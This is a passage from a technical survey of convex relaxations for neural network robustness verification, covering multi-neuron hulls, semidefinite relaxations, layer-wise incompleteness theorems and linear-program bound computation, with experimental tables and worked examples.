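Singh and colleagues combined k-ReLU with DeepPoly in the verifier kPoly. It runs DeepPoly first and, only if that fails, solves a linear program with the joint constraints. They tested kPoly on nine networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset except those that the network misclassified. They also ran RefineZono, an earlier verifier that uses a solver to improve bounds that are quick to compute. The table shows the number of images verified on five of the networks, with the average time per image in brackets.

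| Network | Images | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) |
| Digits, small convolutional | 980 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) |
| Digits, large convolutional | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) |
| Photographs, residual | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) |

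The last three networks were trained for robustness, and kPoly gains little on them. On the first network, part of the gain comes from recomputing the range of each pre-activation, with the ReLUs of one layer treated exactly, rather than from relaxing several nodes together.

On the small convolutional digit network, using joint hulls instead of triangles raised the number of images kPoly verified from 20 to 35 out of the first 100. The run with triangles averaged 9 seconds per image, while the full test with joint hulls averaged 477 seconds per image on this network.

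Singh and colleagues also measured the box of possible outputs for a digit classifier with layers of 200 nodes. Its volume was $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ with triangles, $5.1 \times 10^7$ with pairs and $3.0 \times 10^5$ with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so these volumes exaggerate the difference. The average side lengths are about 29, 5.9 and 3.5.

Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34% more on networks with S-shaped activations. It verified a driving network with more than 100,000 nodes within a few minutes.

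Ma and colleagues compared the hull methods on random polytopes with two to four pre-activations. WraLU's sets were 0.05 to 0.2 times the size of the triangles' and 0.4 to 0.7 times the size of those from PRIMA's algorithm. WraLU was at least ten times faster than the exact method and up to 30 times faster than PRIMA's algorithm, and it could handle groups of eight nodes within 10 seconds. The effect on verification was smaller. With WraLU inside it, PRIMA verified about as many images as before in as little as half the time. It was faster because WraLU computes hulls more quickly and produces fewer inequalities, which makes the linear programs smaller.

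### Joint constraints for a few chosen nodes

If most of the error comes from a few nodes, adding joint constraints for the others wastes time. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) keep single-node bounds for most of the network and use joint constraints on only two or three nodes at a time.

Their method runs DeepPoly and then scores every unstable node by the width of the output bounds that remain when the node's case is fixed. Exact verifiers use similar scores to decide which node to split into its two cases. The method picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the top two or three nodes from it. For two nodes, it looks for inequalities of the form

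$$\pm(y_1 - s_1 z_1) \pm (y_2 - s_2 z_2) \le d,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the nodes' upper or lower lines. There are four choices of signs for two nodes, and 20 combinations for three if we include the pairs among them. Only the constant $d$ remains to be found.

In the two-node example, the upper edges have slope ½. The triangles bound each of $y_1 - \tfrac12 z_1$ and $y_2 - \tfrac12 z_2$ by 1, so the sum of the two is at most 2. The method tightens this by bounding the sum separately for each of the four sign patterns and keeping the largest bound. Under every pattern the sum equals $\tfrac12(|z_1| + |z_2|)$, which is at most 1. With $d = 1$, the method's inequality is the joint inequality found above divided by 2, so the method recovers the joint inequality without computing a hull.

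A linear program then uses the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network, and the process repeats up to ten times. Shmuel and Katz added this method to Marabou, a complete verifier that normally computes bounds with DeepPoly and splits nodes when those bounds are inconclusive. They changed only the first round of bounds. For comparison, they also built a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all unstable nodes. The table shows how many robustness questions each version answered within 235 minutes and its average time on those questions.

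| Network | Questions | DeepPoly only | A few chosen nodes | Nearly all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, product and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
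| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Over all six networks, the partial method settled 301 questions, while DeepPoly alone settled 202. Of the 99 extra answers, 65 were for the network with eight layers of 100 nodes. The average times are hard to compare because each version settled a different set of questions. Shmuel and Katz note that many easy questions took longer with the extra constraints.

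Runs with constraints on nearly all nodes usually hit the time limit, but on the softmax network they settled every question, so more coupling still helps when there is time to compute it. The experiments don't show how the partial method compares with the established joint hulls, because they include neither k-ReLU nor PRIMA and none of the networks uses only ordinary ReLUs.

### Coupling nodes through products

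A semidefinite relaxation couples all the nodes without choosing groups. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU by two inequalities and a quadratic equation:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y - z) = 0.$$

The equation allows only $y = 0$ or $y = z$, and the inequalities require the larger of the two. We can also write the limits on an input as a quadratic inequality, $(U - x)(x - L) \ge 0$.

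To make these constraints linear, we introduce a new variable for every product. For one node with a single input $x$, the variables form the matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x & y \\ x & x^2 & xy \\ y & xy & y^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The constraints are now linear in the entries of $P$, but those entries must also be products of $x$ and $y$. This holds exactly when $P$ has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first, and is positive semidefinite, meaning that $a^\top P a \ge 0$ for every vector $a$. The rank condition is not convex, so the relaxation drops it and keeps the positive semidefinite condition, which is convex. The same construction works for a whole network, with one row for each input and each node.

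Once we drop the rank condition, the entry for $x^2$ no longer has to equal the square of the entry for $x$. But it cannot be smaller, and the same is true of every linear expression $q$ in the variables:

$$(\text{value of } q)^2 \le \text{entry for } q^2 .$$

Take $q = 2y - z$. Its square is $4y^2 - 4yz + z^2$, and the ReLU equation makes the first two terms cancel. If $Z$ is the entry for $z^2$, then $2y - z \le \sqrt{Z}$, or

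$$y \le \tfrac12\big(z + \sqrt{Z}\big).$$

For the two-node sum, this gives $y_1 + y_2 \le x_1 + \tfrac12(\sqrt{Z_1} + \sqrt{Z_2})$. The nodes are coupled through $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, which add up to at most 4 because $(x_1 + x_2)^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$. Their square roots therefore add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. The resulting bound is $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, and the relaxation attains it. This is tighter than the bound of 3 from triangles but looser than the exact maximum of 2 from the joint hull.

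### When the semidefinite relaxation beats the triangle

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proposed this relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They report that it is tighter than earlier relaxations and gives meaningful guarantees on three networks that were not trained with it in mind. The improvement comes from coupling the nodes, since no convex relaxation of a single ReLU with one input is tighter than the triangle.

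The semidefinite relaxation can even be looser than the triangle. If $z$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, the quadratic limit gives $Z \le (l+u)z - lu$. For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, this allows $y = \tfrac12\sqrt3 \approx 0.87$ at $z = 0$, where the triangle allows only 0.75. The two agree if the interval is symmetric about zero. Later versions add the triangle's upper edge as a separate constraint, so they are never looser than triangles built on the same bounds.

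The next table compares upper bounds for four small objectives. The semidefinite column uses the relaxation without the triangle's upper edge, although adding it would not change these four values.

| Objective to maximise | True value | Triangles | Vector-input node hulls | Hulls of all pairs | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-node sum, $y_1 + y_2$ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Two-node sum minus $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
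| Difference of two copied nodes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MaxCut on three joined points | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.60 |

On the MaxCut network, the semidefinite relaxation is the only one of the four that improves on the triangle relaxation, because it couples all six nodes at once. It gives no improvement on the copied nodes.

Further products can fix this. The actual outputs of the copied nodes satisfy $y_1(y_2 - x) \ge 0$ and $y_2(y_1 - x) \ge 0$, since no factor is negative. Adding the two inequalities and replacing $y_i x$ with $y_i^2$ gives $(y_1 - y_2)^2 \le 0$, so the outputs must be equal. Inequalities obtained by multiplying two valid linear inequalities are called RLT cuts, after the reformulation-linearisation technique. A network has very many possible cuts, so solvers use only some.

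### Faster semidefinite certification

The matrix has a row for every node, and the time to solve the problem grows with the cube of the network's size. A common remedy is to replace the large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of consecutive layers. Even so, semidefinite methods require too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 nodes, according to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They are also inexact, so *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2024) splits the input set into parts to reduce the remaining error.

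Classifiers with many classes add another cost, because a verifier normally solves one problem for each wrong class. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine these into a single problem. They give each wrong class $j$ a variable $\beta_j$ that is 1 if this class is the strongest rival and 0 otherwise, and minimise

$$f_t(x) - \sum_j \beta_j f_j(x), \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 1,$$

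where $t$ is the right class. The products $\beta_j f_j$ fit naturally into a semidefinite relaxation, which already has variables for products. They also remove stable nodes from the matrix. An inactive node simply disappears, and an active one becomes a linear function of earlier nodes. Removing active nodes creates products between distant layers that the small matrices do not contain, so the method replaces these products with linear bounds and loses some tightness.

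They compared their method with two earlier ones that solve a separate problem for each class. Both use the triangle's upper edge and small matrices for consecutive layers, and one also adds 10% of the RLT cuts. The new method could include 60% of the cuts on the second network and all of them on the other two. The table shows how many of the correctly classified images each method certified and its average time per image.

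| Network | New method | Per class, with cuts | Per class, without cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9×100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
| Digits, 9×200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | one image took 92,776 s | one image took 72,136 s |

The new method's advantage is clearest with 100 classes. It took about 35 minutes per image, while each of the earlier methods took most of a day or longer on the single image tested. With ten classes, the older method without cuts was much faster on both networks and certified more images on the smaller one. Boyer and colleagues attribute part of that difference in certified images to the removal of active nodes.

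*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the coupling between nodes but avoids solving a semidefinite program for the whole network. It uses semidefinite theory to derive a linear bound on a layer's outputs, which a fast verifier can pass through the network like any other linear bound. The method is for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so the inputs fill a ball instead of a box. If a verifier encloses an $n$-dimensional ball in a box, the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The new bound uses the ball directly, with one extra parameter per layer, and can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter than bounds that treat each node separately. The method ran on networks with up to 65,000 nodes.

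A layer's weights usually stretch and rotate the ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses it in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be much larger if the tilted one is narrow. *Affine-Image Propagation* keeps the tilted shape. Doing this directly would require a large semidefinite constraint, so the method uses a stricter condition that takes less computation to check. After rescaling, each diagonal entry of the matrix must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Chiu and colleagues report that, on five image classifiers trained without limits on how strongly they amplify small input changes, the method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

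## What is lost between layers

The joint layer hull is exact for linear functions of one layer's inputs and outputs, but the rest of the network is usually not a linear function of those outputs. A relaxation that uses the joint hull of every layer can therefore still have a gap. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden layers.

### A hull that contains the wrong point

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute

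$$u_1 = \max(0, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \max(0, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

The rest of the network computes

$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

using two ReLUs for each absolute value, as in the MaxCut network. The task is to find the minimum of $f$.

We first find the set $U$ of pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ that can occur. The two pre-activations sum to $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. If both are positive, then $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. If only one is positive, its output can reach 2 and the other output is 0. So $U$ is a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two line segments along the axes, from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$.

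On the triangle, neither coordinate exceeds 1, so $f = 2 - u_1 - u_2$, which is at least 1. On a spike, one coordinate is 0 and alone contributes 1 to $f$, so $f$ is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The convex hull of $U$ is the larger triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. It contains $(1,1)$, the midpoint of the two spike ends, where $f = 0$. The inputs $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ produce the spike ends, so the relaxation pairs $(1,1)$ with the midpoint of those inputs, $(-1,0)$. At that input, the real first layer outputs $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and the network outputs 1.

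The relaxed minimum is exactly 0, because $f$ is a sum of ReLU outputs and every relaxation considered so far keeps those nonnegative. Triangles and interval arithmetic also give 0, so on this network the joint hulls take much more computation without improving the bound on the minimum.

### Why later layers cannot remove the point

Split a network into a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$, so that $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$. Let $S$ be the convex set of intermediate values $u$ that the relaxation of the first part allows. It contains every value that $f_1$ actually takes, so it contains their convex hull.

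To relax the next layer soundly, the verifier must build a set that contains the layer's true output for every $u$ in $S$, because it has no way of telling which of these values are spurious. The same applies to each later layer. Every $u$ in $S$ can therefore continue to the output along the path that the real second part would compute from it, and this path satisfies all the later constraints. No constraint links $u$'s predecessors directly to its successors, so nothing else can exclude the path. Mao and colleagues conclude that

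$$\text{relaxed minimum} \;\le\; \min_{u \,\in\, \operatorname{conv} f_1(X)} f_2(u).$$

The bound can be no tighter than the optimum of the second part over the convex hull of the first part's outputs. With two hidden layers, each relaxed by its joint hull, the bound equals that optimum, because the second part then has a single hidden layer and relaxing it by its joint hull doesn't loosen the bound any further.

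A loss occurs only if the reachable set $f_1(X)$ is nonconvex, so that its hull contains spurious points, and $f_2$ is lower at one of these points than at every reachable point. An affine $f_2$ never meets the second condition, but for every nonconvex reachable set there is some $f_2$ that does. For any spurious point $p$, $f_2$ can compute $\sum_i |u_i - p_i|$, which is 0 at $p$ and positive on the whole reachable set.

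Whether the joint hulls give an exact bound also depends on the objective. In the example, the maximum of $f$ over $U$ is 2, attained at $(0,0)$ and at both spike ends. Since $f$ is a convex function of $u$, its maximum over the hull is at a corner, and all three corners are in $U$. The joint hulls therefore give the range 0 to 2, where only the upper bound is exact.

### How large the error can be

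For any number $T$ and any input polytope with more than one point, Mao and colleagues construct a network whose relaxed minimum is at least $T$ below the true one. Their construction needs only a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, since a first affine layer can reduce a larger polytope to such an interval. The first hidden layer outputs $u_1 = x + 1$, from a stable node, and $u_2 = \max(0, x)$. The second part computes

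$$2T\,|u_1 - 1| + 2T\,|u_2 - \tfrac12|.$$

In terms of $x$, this is $2T|x| + 2T|\max(0,x) - \tfrac12|$. Its true minimum is $T$, reached at every $x$ between 0 and ½. The relaxation allows $u_2 = \tfrac12$ at $x = 0$, which makes both terms zero.

The first hidden layer has one unstable node, so that node's triangle is already the joint hull of the layer, and nothing is lost inside the layer. The whole error of $T$ arises because the second part of the network takes a point in the middle of the triangle as its input. Negating the output gives the same error for a maximum.

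Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant scales both the error and the true values, so an error that grows with $T$ may not mean that the relaxation is loose relative to the true range. Mao and colleagues therefore also consider the ratio of the relaxed range's width to the true range's width, and prove that it can be arbitrarily large.

An extreme case is the pair of copied nodes whose difference is always 0. If both compute $\max(0,x)$ in the same layer, the joint hull gives exactly 0. If the copies are in successive layers instead, the first layer computes $y_1 = \max(0,x)$ and passes $x$ on through a stable node, and the second layer passes $y_1$ on and computes $y_2 = \max(0,x)$. The second layer's domain is the whole triangle of pairs $(x, y_1)$, including $(0, \tfrac12)$, where $y_2 = 0$. The joint hulls therefore give $y_1 - y_2$ a range from 0 to ½, although the network's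 output is always 0.

### Relaxing several layers at once

The error arises at the boundary between layers, so an obvious remedy is to take the convex hull across that boundary. For every window of $r$ consecutive layers, a cross-layer relaxation takes the convex hull of the layers' joint graph over the convex set of values that reaches them. Mao and colleagues count affine and ReLU layers separately, so the network with the two spikes has five layers: affine, ReLU, affine, ReLU, affine.

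Windows of three layers are enough for that network. One window runs from the first ReLU to the second. The pre-activations entering it form a polytope, the exact affine image of the input square, and the output is linear in the values leaving it. The convex hull over this window therefore gives the true minimum, 1.

But we can make any fixed window fail by adding layers that don't change the network's function. The values $u_1$ and $u_2$ are never negative, so additional ReLU layers can copy them unchanged. With enough copying layers, no window covers both the layer that creates the spikes and the layers that compute the absolute values. The absolute values then depend on the spikes only through the copies of $u$, which the relaxation allows to be $(1,1)$, so the bound is 0 again.

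Letting the window grow with the network does not help. Suppose that it always covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the layers, for some $\alpha$ below 1. If the two parts have $L_1$ and $L_2$ layers, Mao and colleagues add copying layers until the total is

$$L = \left\lceil \max\left(\frac1\alpha,\; \frac{L_1 + L_2 + 1}{1-\alpha}\right)\right\rceil .$$

For windows that cover half the network, the five-layer example becomes 12 layers long. Seven of those layers are copies, and the six-layer windows are too short to bridge them. For windows that cover 90% of the network, it becomes 60 layers long, with 55 copies and windows of 54 layers. Applying the same method to the one-input construction proves that the error can still be arbitrarily large for every $\alpha$ below 1, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the network that a window covers.

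When the window covers the full depth ($\alpha = 1$), the relaxation is the convex hull of the whole network's graph, so it gives the exact optimum of any linear function of the output. The window can leave out the first and last affine layers without loosening the bounds, but no fixed fraction $\alpha < 1$ gives the exact optimum for all networks.

The theorem rules out any general guarantee based on the fraction of layers covered. However, the copying layers are artificial, and a verifier could find and delete them before it starts, so the theorem does not show that a network without such layers needs a window covering nearly all of its layers.

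The argument also extends to activation functions that cannot copy their inputs. For the logistic function, Mao and colleagues take two reachable points whose midpoint is not reachable. An affine map moves the two points to $-c$ and $c$ in every coordinate, which puts the midpoint at 0. The logistic function sends these three values to evenly spaced values, and another affine map moves them back. The midpoint therefore stays the midpoint through any number of layers. It satisfies the constraints of every window it passes through but never becomes reachable. The same holds for the hyperbolic tangent. Mao and colleagues also formalised their results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

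These results add a second limit to the one that Salman and colleagues called the convex relaxation barrier. Shmuel and Katz describe their joint constraints on a few nodes as a way around that barrier, and these constraints do avoid the limit on triangle relaxations. Mao and colleagues call their limit a universal convex barrier because it applies to joint constraints as well. It holds however much computing time is available, whereas the NP-hardness results exclude only methods that run in polynomial time. However, it covers only relaxations that work through the network window by window. It does not cover a semidefinite relaxation with one matrix for all the layers, but the NP-hardness results rule out exact bounds from that relaxation in general, unless P = NP.

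### Which functions have a network with exact bounds

Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact on one and loose on another. With a single lower line of slope 0 at each ReLU, the relaxation gives the earlier network for $|x|$, $2\max(0,x) - x$, a lower bound of −3 for $x$ between −1 and 3. It gives the network $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ a lower bound of 0, the true minimum, because the lower line for both terms is 0.

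Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, therefore ask which functions have at least one network with exact bounds. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks can compute, and call a relaxation precise on a network only if its bounds are exact on every box of inputs. Their results and earlier ones for functions of one input are as follows.

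| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with its lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Triangles | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Joint hull of a layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For monotone functions, the building block is a ramp that is 0 up to $a$, rises to $\beta$ at $b$ and then stays constant:

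$$\beta - \max\!\Big(0,\; \beta - \tfrac{\beta}{b-a}\max(0, x - a)\Big).$$

The input appears only once in a ramp and every operation is monotone, so interval arithmetic maps the ends of an input interval to the ends of the output range. Any nondecreasing piecewise linear function is a constant plus a sum of such ramps. Each ramp is lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end, so adding their output intervals also gives exact bounds.

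Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2022 that no ReLU network for $|x|$ has exact interval bounds on every interval. In the network $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, for instance, the two terms reach their maxima at opposite ends of $[-1, 3]$. Interval arithmetic adds these maxima and gives an upper bound of $3 + 1 = 4$, although the true maximum is 3.

The triangle relaxation is exact for every convex piecewise-linear function of one input. Such a function is an affine function plus a sum of positive multiples of ReLUs, one for each point where the slope changes. The upper edge of each triangle is a chord over the same interval, and the sum of the chords is the chord of the sum. The lower edges are the ReLUs themselves, so together with the affine part they add up to the function. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives $2^k$ equivalent networks for a function with $k$ bends.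 The triangle relaxation is exact on all of these networks, while DeepPoly with lower slope 0 is exact on only one.

A nonconvex function needs negative multiples of some ReLUs, and the triangle relaxation can lose precision on these. The joint hull is still exact, because one hidden layer can represent every piecewise linear function of one input and the output is linear in that layer's values.

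### Why the maximum of two inputs defeats triangles

With two inputs, some functions have no finite ReLU network whose triangle bounds are exact on every box, even though the functions are monotone and convex. Baader and colleagues prove this for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Its true range on a box is easy to compute, because a monotone function takes its extreme values at two known corners. The proof reduces any finite ReLU network for the maximum to the one-node network $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, for which the triangle bound is known to be too high.

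1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is affine. Some point of the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ therefore has a small square around it in which every ReLU is stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. The computed bounds become exact as the square shrinks to a point, so in a small enough square the verifier also recognises the stable nodes.
2. Stable nodes are affine, so they can be absorbed into the rest of the network. The input of every remaining ReLU changes sign where $t = x_1 - x_2$ does.
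3. A weighted sum of such ReLUs bends only at $t = 0$, so it equals $\gamma t + \alpha \max(0,t)$ for some $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. Applying a further ReLU to an expression of this form gives another expression of the same form. Each replacement keeps the function and makes the triangle bounds tighter or leaves them unchanged. Repeating it collapses the network to an affine function plus one multiple of $\max(0,t)$.
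4. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. On a square of side $s$ centred on the diagonal, its triangle bound is $s/2$ too high. The original network's bound is at least as loose.

The argument applies to every relaxation looser than the triangle relaxation, including intervals and DeepPoly. It does not apply to the vector-input node hull or the joint layer hull, both of which are exact for the one-node network on every box.

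The guaranteed error may be tiny, because the square has to be small enough to avoid every other boundary between regions. An older theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) shows that much more is possible when the bounds don't have to be exact. For every continuous function on a compact domain and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a network whose interval bounds are within $\epsilon$ of the function's true range on every box. So the maximum can be approximated by networks on which even interval arithmetic is nearly exact. However, the construction needs wider networks as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and Baader and colleagues note that interval-based methods fail in practice on realistic networks.

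### An equivalent network with exact bounds

For joint layer hulls, Mao and colleagues prove a positive result. Given any network $f$ and an input polytope $X$, some network $g$ equals $f$ on $X$ and has exact bounds there. They obtain $g$ by adding a clipping step at the end. If $y$ is an output of $f$, with true minimum $m$ and true maximum $n$, the step computes

$$m + \max(0, y - m) - \max(0, y - n).$$

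This returns $y$ whenever $y$ lies between $m$ and $n$, so it never alters a real output. It replaces larger values with $n$ and smaller ones with $m$. For every $y$, real or spurious, the first ReLU's output minus the second's is between 0 and $n - m$. These two inequalities are linear, so they also hold on the joint hull, and the relaxed output stays between $m$ and $n$ however loose the relaxation of $f$ is.

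Suppose the true range of $f$ is 1 to 2 and its relaxation gives 0 to 3. After the clipping step, joint hulls give exactly 1 to 2. Separate triangles for the two ReLUs give ⅔ to 2⅓, because they ignore that both nodes depend on the same $y$.

Mao and colleagues say that the construction is not practical because it requires $m$ and $n$, the numbers that the verifier is meant to find. Guessing them would not work. If we clipped the output at $m = 5$, the relaxation would give a minimum of at least 5 for any network. This bound would be true of $g$, but we could apply it to $f$ only if we knew that the two were equal on $X$, and checking that requires proving that $f$ never falls below 5.

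Mao and colleagues contrast this theorem with the impossibility result for the maximum, and present exact bounds on an equivalent network as something that no single-neuron relaxation can achieve. But their theorem fixes one input set in advance, while the impossibility result concerns all boxes at once. For a fixed set, a different clipping step works even with interval arithmetic:

$$n - \max\big(0,\; n - m - \max(0, y - m)\big).$$

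The inner ReLU is at least 0, so the outer one lies between 0 and $n - m$, and the output lies between $m$ and $n$. For the maximum of two numbers on the unit square, this gives the network

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - x_2 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

whose triangle bounds there are exactly 0 and 1. On the smaller square from 0 to ½ the clipping has no effect, and triangles give an upper bound of ¾ where the true maximum is ½.

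The relaxations differ mainly in whether a single network can have exact bounds on every box. For the maximum function, such a network exists with joint layer hulls but not with triangles. The clipping construction does not extend the joint-hull result to all piecewise linear functions, because $m$ and $n$ change with the box.

### What this means for a given network

In all the incompleteness theorems, the relaxation is fixed first and a network is then constructed to make it loose. The theorems show that for every window length there is a network with a large gap, but the gap for a network trained to recognise digits has to be measured experimentally.

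Mao and colleagues show that joint layer hulls are exact for a particular network if the set of values reachable after each layer is a convex polytope. Each reachable set is then its own convex hull, so the relaxation adds no spurious intermediate values. The usual network for the maximum of several numbers meets this condition on a box, as does any network whose nodes are all stable. If an input set fails the condition, a verifier can split the set into parts that satisfy it.

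A bound can be exact even when the condition does not hold, as it is for the maximum of the network with the two spikes. Running the real network on the input from the relaxed solution can confirm that a bound is exact, or at least limit the gap. For the minimum in the spike example, that input is $(-1, 0)$, where the relaxed value is 0 and the real output is 1. The gap is therefore at most 1, and in this case it is exactly 1.

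Practical verifiers do not reach the limit these theorems describe. Mao and colleagues classify k-ReLU and PRIMA as looser versions of the joint layer hull, and a cutting-plane method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) as a looser version of the hull of the whole network. When one of these methods fails to verify an image, the cause may be the nodes it did not group, the approximate hulls it used for the groups, or the convex sets it passed between layers, and a count of verified images does not show which.

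The choice of relaxation can also affect the network itself, because certified training adjusts the weights to improve a relaxed bound and so make the network easier to verify. Baader and colleagues report that the leading methods use interval arithmetic, which limits the network so strongly that its ordinary accuracy suffers. Tighter relaxations have usually given worse results, and one explanation is that they make training harder to optimise. Baader and colleagues hypothesise that tighter relaxations would produce better networks if this difficulty were overcome, because more networks have exact bounds under them. Mao and colleagues suggest training with joint relaxations of several nodes for the same reason, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

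## Computing the bound: linear programs, duals and propagation

After a relaxation is chosen, a verifier still has to compute or bound the best value over the relaxed set. With the triangle relaxation, computing it exactly means solving linear programs, about two for every node in the network. Faster verifiers avoid linear programming, but their bounds may be looser.

### The linear program for a deep network

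Let the network have $K$ hidden layers. Write $y^{(0)}$ for the input, and $z^{(k)}$ and $y^{(k)}$ for the pre-activations and outputs of layer $k$. If every node is unstable, the relaxed problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & c \cdot y^{(K)} + c_0 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & y^{(0)} \in X, \\
& z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} y^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \\
& y^{(k)}_i \ge 0, \quad y^{(k)}_i \ge z^{(k)}_i, \quad y^{(k)}_i \le \frac{u_i\,(z^{(k)}_i - l_i)}{u_i - l_i},
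\end{aligned}
$$

for every layer $k$ from 1 to $K$ and every node $i$ in it. Each node has its own $l_i$ and $u_i$. For a stable node, the equation $y = z$ or $y = 0$ replaces the three inequalities.

To write this program, we need $l$ and $u$ for every node. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives them exactly if $X$ is a box. For a node in a later layer, Salman and colleagues solve the same kind of program on the layers before it, minimizing the node's pre-activation to get $l$ and maximizing it to get $u$. These bounds define the node's triangle, which we then add to the programs for the next layer.

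The programs grow with depth, and a practical network can have millions of nodes. The bounds for nodes in the same layer don't depend on each other, so Salman and colleagues computed them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. The two copied nodes both compute $\max(0, x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, so a third node that takes their outputs and computes $y_3 = \max(0, y_1 - y_2)$ always outputs 0. But the triangles of the two copies allow $y_1 - y_2$ to lie anywhere between −½ and ½. The third node therefore looks unstable and gets its own triangle, which allows $y_3$ to reach ½.

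Bounds that take less computation make this worse. Interval arithmetic puts $y_1 - y_2$ between −1 and 1, which gives the third triangle the upper edge $y_3 \le \tfrac12(y_1 - y_2 + 1)$. Even if we then exactly solve the final linear program, whose constraints imply $y_1 - y_2 \le \tfrac12$, the bound on $y_3$ is ¾ instead of ½. Salman and colleagues expect this effect to be a particular problem in very deep and recurrent networks.

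### How much work to spend on the bounds

Linear programs are only one way to compute the bounds $l$ and $u$. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* compares five ways to compute them for exact solvers. If nothing restricts the network's outputs, we can drop all the layers after the node being bounded. In the smaller problem that remains, we can either relax the earlier ReLUs or model them exactly with binary variables.

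In one experiment, the task was to minimise one network's output while keeping a second network's output equal to a fixed number. The largest networks had six inputs and hidden layers of 80, 40 and 40 nodes. The solver had 600 seconds for each of five problems, including time spent on bounds.

| How the bounds were computed | Average time on bounds | Average time on the problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
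| Interval arithmetic | 0.3 s | 433 s | 2 of 5 |
| Linear programs with all ReLUs relaxed | 6 s | 295 s | 3 of 5 |
| Exact ReLUs, later layers dropped | 196 s | 78 s | 5 of 5 |
| Exact ReLUs before the node, relaxed ReLUs from its layer on | 335 s | 128 s | 3 of 5 |
| All ReLUs exact, all layers kept | 473 s | 69 s | 3 of 5 |

The last three procedures had one second for each bound. If time ran out, they used the best bound the solver had proved so far, which is still valid. Dropping the later layers worked best here because the resulting small problems were easier to finish within the second. For networks with up to three inputs, which were also smaller, interval arithmetic gave the shortest total time.

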